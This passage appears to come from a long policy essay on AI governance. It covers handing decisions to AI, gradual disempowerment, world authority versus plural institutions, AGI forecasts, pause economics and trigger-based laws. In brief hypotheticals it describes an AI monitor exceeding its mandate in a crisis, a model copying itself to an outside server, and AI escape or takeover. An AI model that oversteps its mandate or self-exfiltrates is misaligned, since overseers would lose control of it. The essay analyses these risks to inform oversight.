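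Monitor's mandate would also come under pressure to expand, and Rost describes three ways this could happen. First, legislatures might extend it voluntarily. If Monitor were excellent at finding smuggled chips, they might ask it to inspect biology laboratories, and later to look for tax fraud. Each step would be democratic, but together they would leave elected governments with less and less to do. Second, Monitor might exceed its mandate in a crisis, for example by closing airports during a pandemic. If this saved lives, governments would probably approve it afterwards. Third, the mandate's boundaries are vague. Chips need electricity, so a system that polices chips could claim an interest in energy policy.

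Each route needs a different defence. A constitution that is hard to amend would slow voluntary expansion, crisis rules agreed in advance would limit emergency action, and an independent body could settle disputes about boundaries.

Such limits are hard to enforce even between human institutions. National parliaments in the EU can object that a proposed EU law covers something that should be left to member states. If these objections make up a third of the available votes within eight weeks, the European Commission must review the proposal. Twelve parliaments objected in 2012 to a proposal on the right to collective action, and the Commission withdrew it. But the Commission could have kept the proposal, and it said it withdrew it for lack of support among governments.

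Rost also responds to the charge that criteria from democratic theory settle the answer in advance. He argues for stating the democratic commitments openly, so that people can ask whether the fault for each failure lies with the arrangement or with the theory. Anyone who wants a more favourable verdict would need another basis for legitimacy, perhaps results alone, and another protection against arbitrary power.

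This reply partly concedes the point. If legitimacy requires reasons that citizens can follow, a ruler whose reasons they cannot follow is illegitimate almost by definition. The objection is much weaker against the failures of subsidiarity and resilience. If every country relied on Monitor and it broke down, the damage would worry even someone who cared only about results.

### The dispute of November 2026

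Companies began arguing publicly about handing decisions to AI on 25 November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that many people at Anthropic thought humanity should give some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Her unnamed sources said some employees expected people to hand over authority safely and thought they should in many cases. Supporters usually give the example of self-driving cars. If the cars are clearly safer than human drivers, supporters find it hard to justify letting people drive.

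Mills also collected earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February he said "we really want to turn it over" to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". In a 2024 essay he described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. But he also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions.

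Rivals had already begun to criticise such ideas without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman of OpenAI said, "I want people to have the agency over the future."

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as writing that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He distinguished letting AI govern from letting it complete a task, such as designing a cancer drug. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea". Altman had used the same phrase that month to describe gradually handing over society's future.

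Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei also accused rival chief executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Axios stood by its original story. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that his post did not address his earlier remarks.

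The leaders' stated positions are therefore closer than the argument made them seem. Amodei has a point about products, since all these companies sell systems that do more and more work without supervision. But his distinction between tasks and governing doesn't settle every case. Driving a car is a task and writing the tax code is governing, but an AI system that distributes a country's income would also be governing, even if its owner called this a task. A practical test is whether the people affected can change the system's rules and take the job back. A city that replaces its bus drivers with software can hire drivers again, at least for some years, but letting AI decide who gets paid in a country may change who has the power to object.

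It is unclear how many people in the industry favour a handover. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, called the expectation of one "the silent consensus" in a Harvard lecture that he adapted as an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (2026). He said people in the industry "share the intuition that it is inevitable" but do not necessarily think it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes an unnamed builder at a large AI lab who sounded resigned to rule by a benevolent AI. He said it was not his preferred outcome, but "I cannot see any other option for where humanity will go." One anonymous remark cannot show how common this view is, but if many builders think a handover is inevitable, they may put less effort into preventing it.

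### Losing influence without a takeover

People could also lose control by handing tasks to AI one at a time, without ever deciding to let it govern. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this could happen even if AI improved slowly and no system escaped control or tried to seize power.

The argument starts from the reasons economies and governments serve people at all. Some are explicit, such as votes and purchases. Others come from institutions' need for human work. About 60% of American national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Businesses serve people largely because people have wages to spend. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which has given them reasons to build schools and extend political rights.

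If AI did most of the work, those reasons would weaken. A company that kept people in charge of every decision would lose customers to faster rivals. As wages shrank, governments would raise more of their money from AI companies and less from workers. An automated police force would not refuse to fire on a crowd. Elections could continue, but politicians would rely on AI systems for advice and for drafting and carrying out laws.

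Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to states funded by oil revenue, which have less need to listen to their citizens. But this outcome is not certain. Norway has large oil revenues and is still a democracy, probably in part because its democratic institutions were strong before it found oil. This is another reason to strengthen institutions before AI replaces most human labour.

The process could end with people still rich but less influential, as the economy devotes more and more of its resources to purposes nobody chose. It could also end worse, with AI systems outbidding people for land and energy until many people cannot afford basic necessities.

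Solving a problem in one part of society can create one in another. If workers lose their wages, a government can tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But people would then rely on the government for money, and the government would have less need of them. The $1,450 a year from sharing 1% of a much larger economy would therefore be safer as a legal right, or as income from shares people own, than as a grant that a president could cancel, though even a legal right needs courts that will enforce it against the government.

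Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the loss of human influence, for example by tracking AI's share of the economy and how many major corporate decisions it makes. They also suggest limiting AI ownership of assets, taxing AI revenue, speeding up democratic procedures, and developing AI delegates that represent people's interests. They expect the limits to be mostly temporary, because companies and countries that ignored them would gain an advantage, and they admit that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping this loss.

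*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes making some inefficiency compulsory. Constitutions would protect the budgets of institutions that prevent long-term harm, and people would have to deliberate on the most important decisions even if AI could decide better, because people lose skills they do not use. In Sahoo's simulation, more conventional safeguards delay an irreversible loss of human capacity from 15–20 years to 25–35 years. Those figures depend on the equations he chose, so they are not forecasts. The deliberation requirement could also become a formality, with officials approving whatever the AI recommends.

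*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress, which politics could well disrupt. Castro cites a survey in which 57% of Americans opposed building a data centre in their community. Local opposition can still delay construction, and this influence will be most useful while AI companies still need workers, customers and planning permission.

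### One authority or many

A single world authority could stop the competition that pushes companies and countries to hand over control. MacAskill and Moorhouse see two ways it might arise. A country or coalition could become stronger than all the others combined, or the major powers could agree to stronger global rules because technology was changing too fast for them to manage separately.

The main danger is permanent tyranny. Past tyrannies have ended partly because rulers died, supporters changed their minds or other states defeated them. A world government would have no outside enemies, and AI could give it permanently loyal supporters. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a regime that saves a copy of a perfectly loyal model and keeps replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies. A regime with a 5% chance of falling each year has about a 50% chance of falling within 14 years. If AI reduced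 the annual chance to 0.1%, it would take almost 700 years to reach a 50% chance of falling.

Many overlapping centres of power would protect better against this. If one government became a tyranny, people could flee to another, and other governments could learn from its mistakes. Rost draws on the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who argued that diverse institutions with overlapping powers are less likely to fail together.

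But it takes only one centre to build an uncontrolled superintelligence. If twenty independent projects each had a 1% chance of doing so in a given year, there would be about an 18% chance that at least one did. Competition between many centres would also speed up the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn suggest a middle course, which they call conditional stabilization. The world should be able to impose strong central control if it cannot otherwise avoid a catastrophe, but need not use that power in normal times. But a tyrant would want to capture this power, and might invent an emergency as an excuse to use it.

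A central body would be safer if it had the power to stop dangerous projects but not to build its own superintelligence. It could inspect data centres and halt a training run, while courts, armies, taxes and most other AI policy stayed with national and local governments. Without a superintelligence to enforce its orders, the body would still depend on member states. This would limit abuse but also make it harder to stop a great power that refused to comply.

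The location of the chips matters for the same reason. Putting them all in a few places would make them easy to inspect but also easier to seize. Registered sites in many countries, each with inspectors from several governments, would take more work to monitor but be much harder to seize.

Expiry dates can keep some of these powers reversible. Permission to build superintelligence should lapse unless people renew it, because they can restart a paused project but may be unable to recall a finished system. Emergency powers should lapse too. A halt on development should instead continue until a large majority ends it in one of a series of regular votes, with no single-country veto. If the halt expired automatically, one government could restart the race by blocking renewal, while vetoes like those in the MIRI draft would let one government prolong the halt forever. Regular votes would avoid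 both problems, but the United States and China would have to be persuaded to give up their vetoes.

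## Whether controls for AGI are premature

Proposed controls for AGI include halts, inspectorates and worldwide votes, though nobody has built the technology yet. Some critics think no control over superintelligence would be adequate, while others think it is too early to try. The claim that controls are premature combines four objections: AGI is too ill-defined to regulate, it is distant or will spread slowly, early rules lock in mistakes and protect established companies, and the subject draws attention away from harms AI already causes. These objections need separate answers, since a precise definition of AGI, for example, would not reassure someone who expects it in 2060.

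### Laws about something nobody can define

Hatta (2025), in *Several Issues Regarding Data Governance in AGI*, reports that some scholars consider it premature to regulate technologies that do not exist and may never. People cannot obey a rule if they cannot tell what it covers. This matters most when they could go to prison for breaking it, as under the Sanders–Casar bill.

The requirements of some AGI definitions also change as AI improves. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that automating a task makes it cheap, so people shift to work that machines cannot yet do. If AGI means AI that can do all economically valuable work, each advance changes which work counts.

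Lawmakers can avoid the problem by leaving AGI out of the statute, as California did in SB 53. A law could also name a particular ability. Hatta takes this approach, borrowing a 2017 definition that covers systems able to improve or copy themselves. The objection is therefore a strong one against a ban on "AGI" but a very weak one against rules on training runs, security or incident reports.

### Slow diffusion

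Narayanan and Kapoor argue that society has time because inventing AI methods, developing products and getting people to adopt them are separate stages, each with its own limits on how fast it can happen. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because owners first had to redesign buildings and jobs around it. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how quickly developers could expand testing on real roads.

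Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, and found that most used decades-old statistical techniques. A more complex tool, Epic's system for predicting sepsis, did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it partly depended on doctors having spotted the illness first.

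"AI as Normal Technology" concludes that economic change will take decades even if AI methods improve very fast. It also argues that benefits and risks will come mainly from deployment, so a sudden advance in a laboratory matters less. If this is right, restrictions designed for superintelligence would make things worse, because they would concentrate the market and leave many products dependent on a few models with the same flaws.

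The economic part of this argument has held up well, since AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). The claim about risk has held up less well. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, came from a test inside OpenAI rather than from a product in use. AI research may also be an exception to slow adoption, because a developer that automates its own research does not first have to persuade outside institutions such as hospitals or regulators. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* argues more generally that gradual early effects do not show that AI will keep resembling earlier technologies.

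Kapoor and Narayanan have since acknowledged, in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), that the argument from slow diffusion applies to the labour market but not to misuse, because an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. They still oppose broad restrictions on models. Publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most, so restrictions gain little time, and a cheaper way to train models could undo them.

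Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. Programs that find software flaws far faster than any person have been free for years, and defenders used them to fix their own systems. Against biological attacks, Kapoor and Narayanan would screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which helps whether or not the attacker used AI. Resilience is a good strategy for disasters that people can survive and learn from, but it offers much less against a permanent loss of control, after which nobody could adapt.

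### Early mistakes and established companies

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, wants governments to act quickly, but its analysis *The closing window for AI governance* warns that the EU AI Act may be premature and could commit institutions to an approach that does not fit how AI develops. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that regulation can "prematurely freeze" products and ways of organising work. For instance, a law that labelled all hiring software high-risk would treat a program that reads scanned forms the same as one that rejects applicants.

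Compliance also costs small companies more in proportion to their size. If a set of safety reports costs $1 million a year, that is 10% of revenue for a company that earns $10 million and 0.01% for one that earns $10 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic have both asked for stricter laws, and a sceptic can fairly wonder how many smaller rivals could afford to comply.

Lawmakers can reduce both problems. SB 53, for example, does not require safety frameworks from smaller developers. The AI Act was also quicker to amend than to pass. The European Commission proposed changes in November 2025, and they took effect about eight months later. But the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo calls these changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), and argues that the EU bought time without fixing the Act's excessive demands on high-risk systems.

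Delaying regulation can also lead to permanent mistakes. Nobody can recall a model's weights once thousands of people have downloaded them, whereas governments can repeal a bad rule, even if it takes years, as the United States did with its restrictions on encryption software. The risk of early mistakes is therefore a good reason to give rules expiry dates and exempt small companies, but not to leave irreversible steps unregulated.

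### Harms that are already here

Legislatures and regulators have limited time and staff. Deepfakes and biased hiring software hurt people now, while superintelligence has not hurt anyone. A review in the online law journal Jotwell notes that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes and job losses, so someone can reject rules for AGI and still want a great deal of AI regulation.

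The recent changes to the AI Act give this objection some support. They postponed the duties for hiring and credit scoring, while the Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models began on schedule in August 2026. But Raposo says the official language was about simplification and competitiveness, not AGI. When Parliament approved the delays in June, it also approved a ban on "nudifier" apps, which make fake nude images of real people, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). So one law can deal with both kinds of harm. Work on the two probably competes most for the few experts who can test advanced models, and a government can ease that shortage by hiring and training more of them.

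### How long a law takes

Even someone who expects AGI to be years away has to allow for the time it takes to make a law. The table shows the AI Act's progress since the Commission proposed it in April 2021, with dates from the European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) timeline and the amending law.

| Stage of the EU AI Act | Date | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Publication of the final law | July 2024 | 39 |
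| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | 51 |
| Power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | 63 |
| Duties for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring | December 2027 | 79 |
| Full effect | August 2028 | 87 |

The original proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. Lawmakers added one after ChatGPT appeared during negotiations. The timing was fortunate, because a law passed sooner might have left out the models that now matter most. It also shows how much a technology can change before a bill becomes law.

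AI is now moving faster. METR measures the length of the software tasks AI can complete by how long a skilled person would need to do them. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* estimated that this length was doubling every four to four and a half months. If that continued for three years, slightly less than the AI Act took to pass, AI could complete tasks 256 to 512 times as long. The best score on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath also rose quickly, from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026, according to Todd.

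Some laws take effect much faster. A California senator introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and it took effect less than a year later, although it built on a bill that the governor had vetoed in 2024. Laws that need technical standards and new inspectors need an early start, because they can evidently take longer than laws that require companies to publish and report information.

### What forecasters expect

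In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather use it without human researchers than employ the best human researchers without AI. In August, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

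Their main new evidence was METR's investigation of Anthropic. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR estimated that the models' combined test score had risen by about 29 points a year since October 2025, up from about 15 before. That is 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the extra speed. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, AI's contribution alone would make progress roughly 1.7 times as fast as before, the figure that Lifland and colleagues use. However, the public version of METR's report leaves out the evidence for ruling out faster growth in computing power as the cause.

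Zvi Mowshowitz thinks some people are overreacting. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. A much larger panel gave far later dates in April and May, when the Forecasting Research Institute asked when most of its members would agree that AGI exists (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). The survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost.

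| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November | AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz, November | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Panel's median expert, April–May | AGI in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it comes before 2100 |
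| Panel's median superforecaster, April–May | The same | 2047, if it comes before 2100 |

Part of the gap comes from the definitions. A system could take over AI research without being able to run a law firm at a reasonable price. The panel's answers also imply a higher chance of early AGI than they first appear to. The median expert saw an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, in that case, a 25% chance that it would come by 2039, which together imply about a 20% chance by 2039. If work on a law began now and took as long as the AI Act, the law would take full effect in early 2034, in time for AGI in 2039 but far too late for 2027.

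The record of past forecasts supports the earlier dates, at least for what AI can do. Todd scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. Experts had also underestimated it, while company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Todd's own FrontierMath forecast, 32% by the end of 2026, did poorly. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve an open problem of Millennium Prize difficulty until about 2054. Todd thinks AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Similarly, the panel's median expert expected AI to handle tasks of 3.4 hours with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, but a model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

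The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) seems to contradict this. Of the five forecasts it had settled by August, four had failed, including one that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. But the site selects the loudest predictions, which tend to be bold. Some of the failures were near misses, since AI was writing over 90% of Anthropic's code by September 2026. The scenario *AI 2027* was also moderately early. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress had run at about 65% of the pace it predicted, and they later revised that figure to 75%.

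These results make it hard to justify a policy that fails if AGI arrives within five years. They do not show that the next forecast of rapid progress will be right. Most of them concern benchmarks and revenue, and Narayanan and Kapoor warn that the skills that are easiest to test are often the least like real professional work.

### When a pause pays

A government therefore has to choose without knowing when AGI will arrive. Suppose it is considering a pause in frontier development while it strengthens its governance, for example by training inspectors and testing emergency plans. Let *p* be the risk of a disastrous failure without the improvements and *q* the risk with them. Let *L* be the loss from such a failure, *T* the length of the pause in years, and *c* the yearly harm from delay, including the later arrival of medicines and other benefits. Finally, let *r* be the chance that a rival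 continues development anyway, which would leave the risk at *p*.

Without a pause, the expected loss is *pL*. With one, it is *rpL* + (1 − *r*)*qL*, plus the cost of the delay, *cT*. Pausing is better when:

(*p* − *q*)(1 − *r*)*L* > *cT*

Suppose *p* is 5%, *q* 2%, *L* 1,000, *c* 6 and *T* two years. The delay then causes a loss of 12. The pause prevents an expected loss of 15 if the chance that a rival proceeds is 50%, and 9 if it is 70%. The pause is therefore worthwhile only if that chance is below 60%.

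Whether a pause is worthwhile depends on how much it reduces the danger as well as on how large the danger is. If governments did nothing useful during the pause, *q* would equal *p* and the pause would be a waste, however large *p* was. Preparation can also make a pause more worthwhile by shortening it. If officials drafted the rules and trained the inspectors beforehand, so that the pause needed only one year, it would cost 6 and be worthwhile as long as the chance that a rival proceeds was no more than 80%. A government that thinks a pause is premature today can therefore still have good reason to prepare for one.

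Narayanan and Kapoor reject calculations like this as a basis for policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of past crashes, and a poker player can work out the odds from the cards, but neither kind of evidence exists for AI catastrophe. Estimates therefore differ by factors of ten or more. The example supports their objection, because if both risks were ten times lower, a pause at *r* = 50% would prevent a loss of only 1.5 and would clearly not be worth it. A legislature cannot use the formula to decide what to do, but it can use it to identify which disagreement matters. Two people who agree about *p* may still disagree about whether a pause would achieve anything or whether China would join it.

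### Measures that suit both views

Narayanan and Kapoor would instead choose policies that still help, or at least do no harm, if their main assumptions are wrong. Their list includes transparency requirements for developers, reports of harmful incidents, early-warning systems, legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers, and more technical expertise in government. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2027 would also want all of these, because they would reveal problems sooner.

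Other researchers reach similar conclusions from different starting points. Fist and Khan, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, find it unclear how much automated research would speed up AI or how dangerous that would be, but still think the stakes justify some preparation. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that resilience helps a country compete in AI. But agreement among experts has not produced much law. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan had yet to see concrete federal action even on transparency and auditing.

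The two views have common ground, but no policy on the open release of powerful models suits both. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously support open release because it promotes competition and gives defenders access to the models, though they acknowledge that it could make a superintelligence harder to control. A government therefore has to decide which risk to accept.

Shared measures mostly produce information. A regulator can learn from an incident report that a model copied itself to an outside server, but it also needs the power to act on that information. If it had to ask the legislature for that power, it might wait as long as the EU did.

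### Rules that wait for a trigger

A legislature can pass stronger rules now that take effect only if a specified event occurs. For example, a law might require outside approval of training runs once AI had doubled the pace of AI progress. If that never happened, companies would never need the approval. Developers' own thresholds work the same way, but a statute would prevent a company from changing its threshold as it got close to reaching it.

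The trigger has to be measurable, and METR's study of Anthropic shows how hard it is to measure. Its best estimate, 1.9, falls just short of a doubling, but the interval extends to 2.8. With different assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. A law would have to specify whether the rules start when the best estimate reaches the trigger or when the top of the range does. The length of tasks that AI can complete is no easier to use as a trigger. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, consider it unclear what length would correspond to full automation of programming, or whether any finite length would.

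Letting any one of several triggers activate controls reduces the chance of missing the point when they are needed. If three independent triggers each had a 70% chance of detecting that point, at least one would detect it about 97% of the time. But if each also had a 5% chance of a false alarm in a given year, the chance of activating controls by mistake that year would be about 14%. The triggers should also rely on different evidence, because three measurements that all come from the developer could miss the same thing.

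A missed trigger could be worse than having no law, because legislators would believe they had dealt with the problem while the rules went unused. One safeguard is a backstop date on which the rules start unless an independent body certifies that the trigger has not been reached. The European Commission proposed a similar arrangement in November 2025, under which the high-risk duties would start once technical standards and other support were ready, with fixed dates as a backstop. EU lawmakers kept only the fixed dates, which were simpler and gave companies more certainty.

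The law should also say what happens when someone discovers that a trigger was missed. It could require developers to stop further training at once, hand over their records and submit every model built since the trigger for testing. The regulator would need trained staff and written procedures beforehand. Claude's share of Anthropic's research grew so fast in 2026 that an agency that began hiring only after one trigger might still be hiring when the next one passed.

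Even these remedies work only if the system that crossed the line is still under control. Mowshowitz argues that a good plan must work whether superintelligence arrives in 2027 or much later. Triggers meet that test for duties that do some good even if they start late, such as audits and tighter security. They are a poor basis for preventing irreversible steps, because rules against those steps have to apply before anyone is sure the rules are needed.
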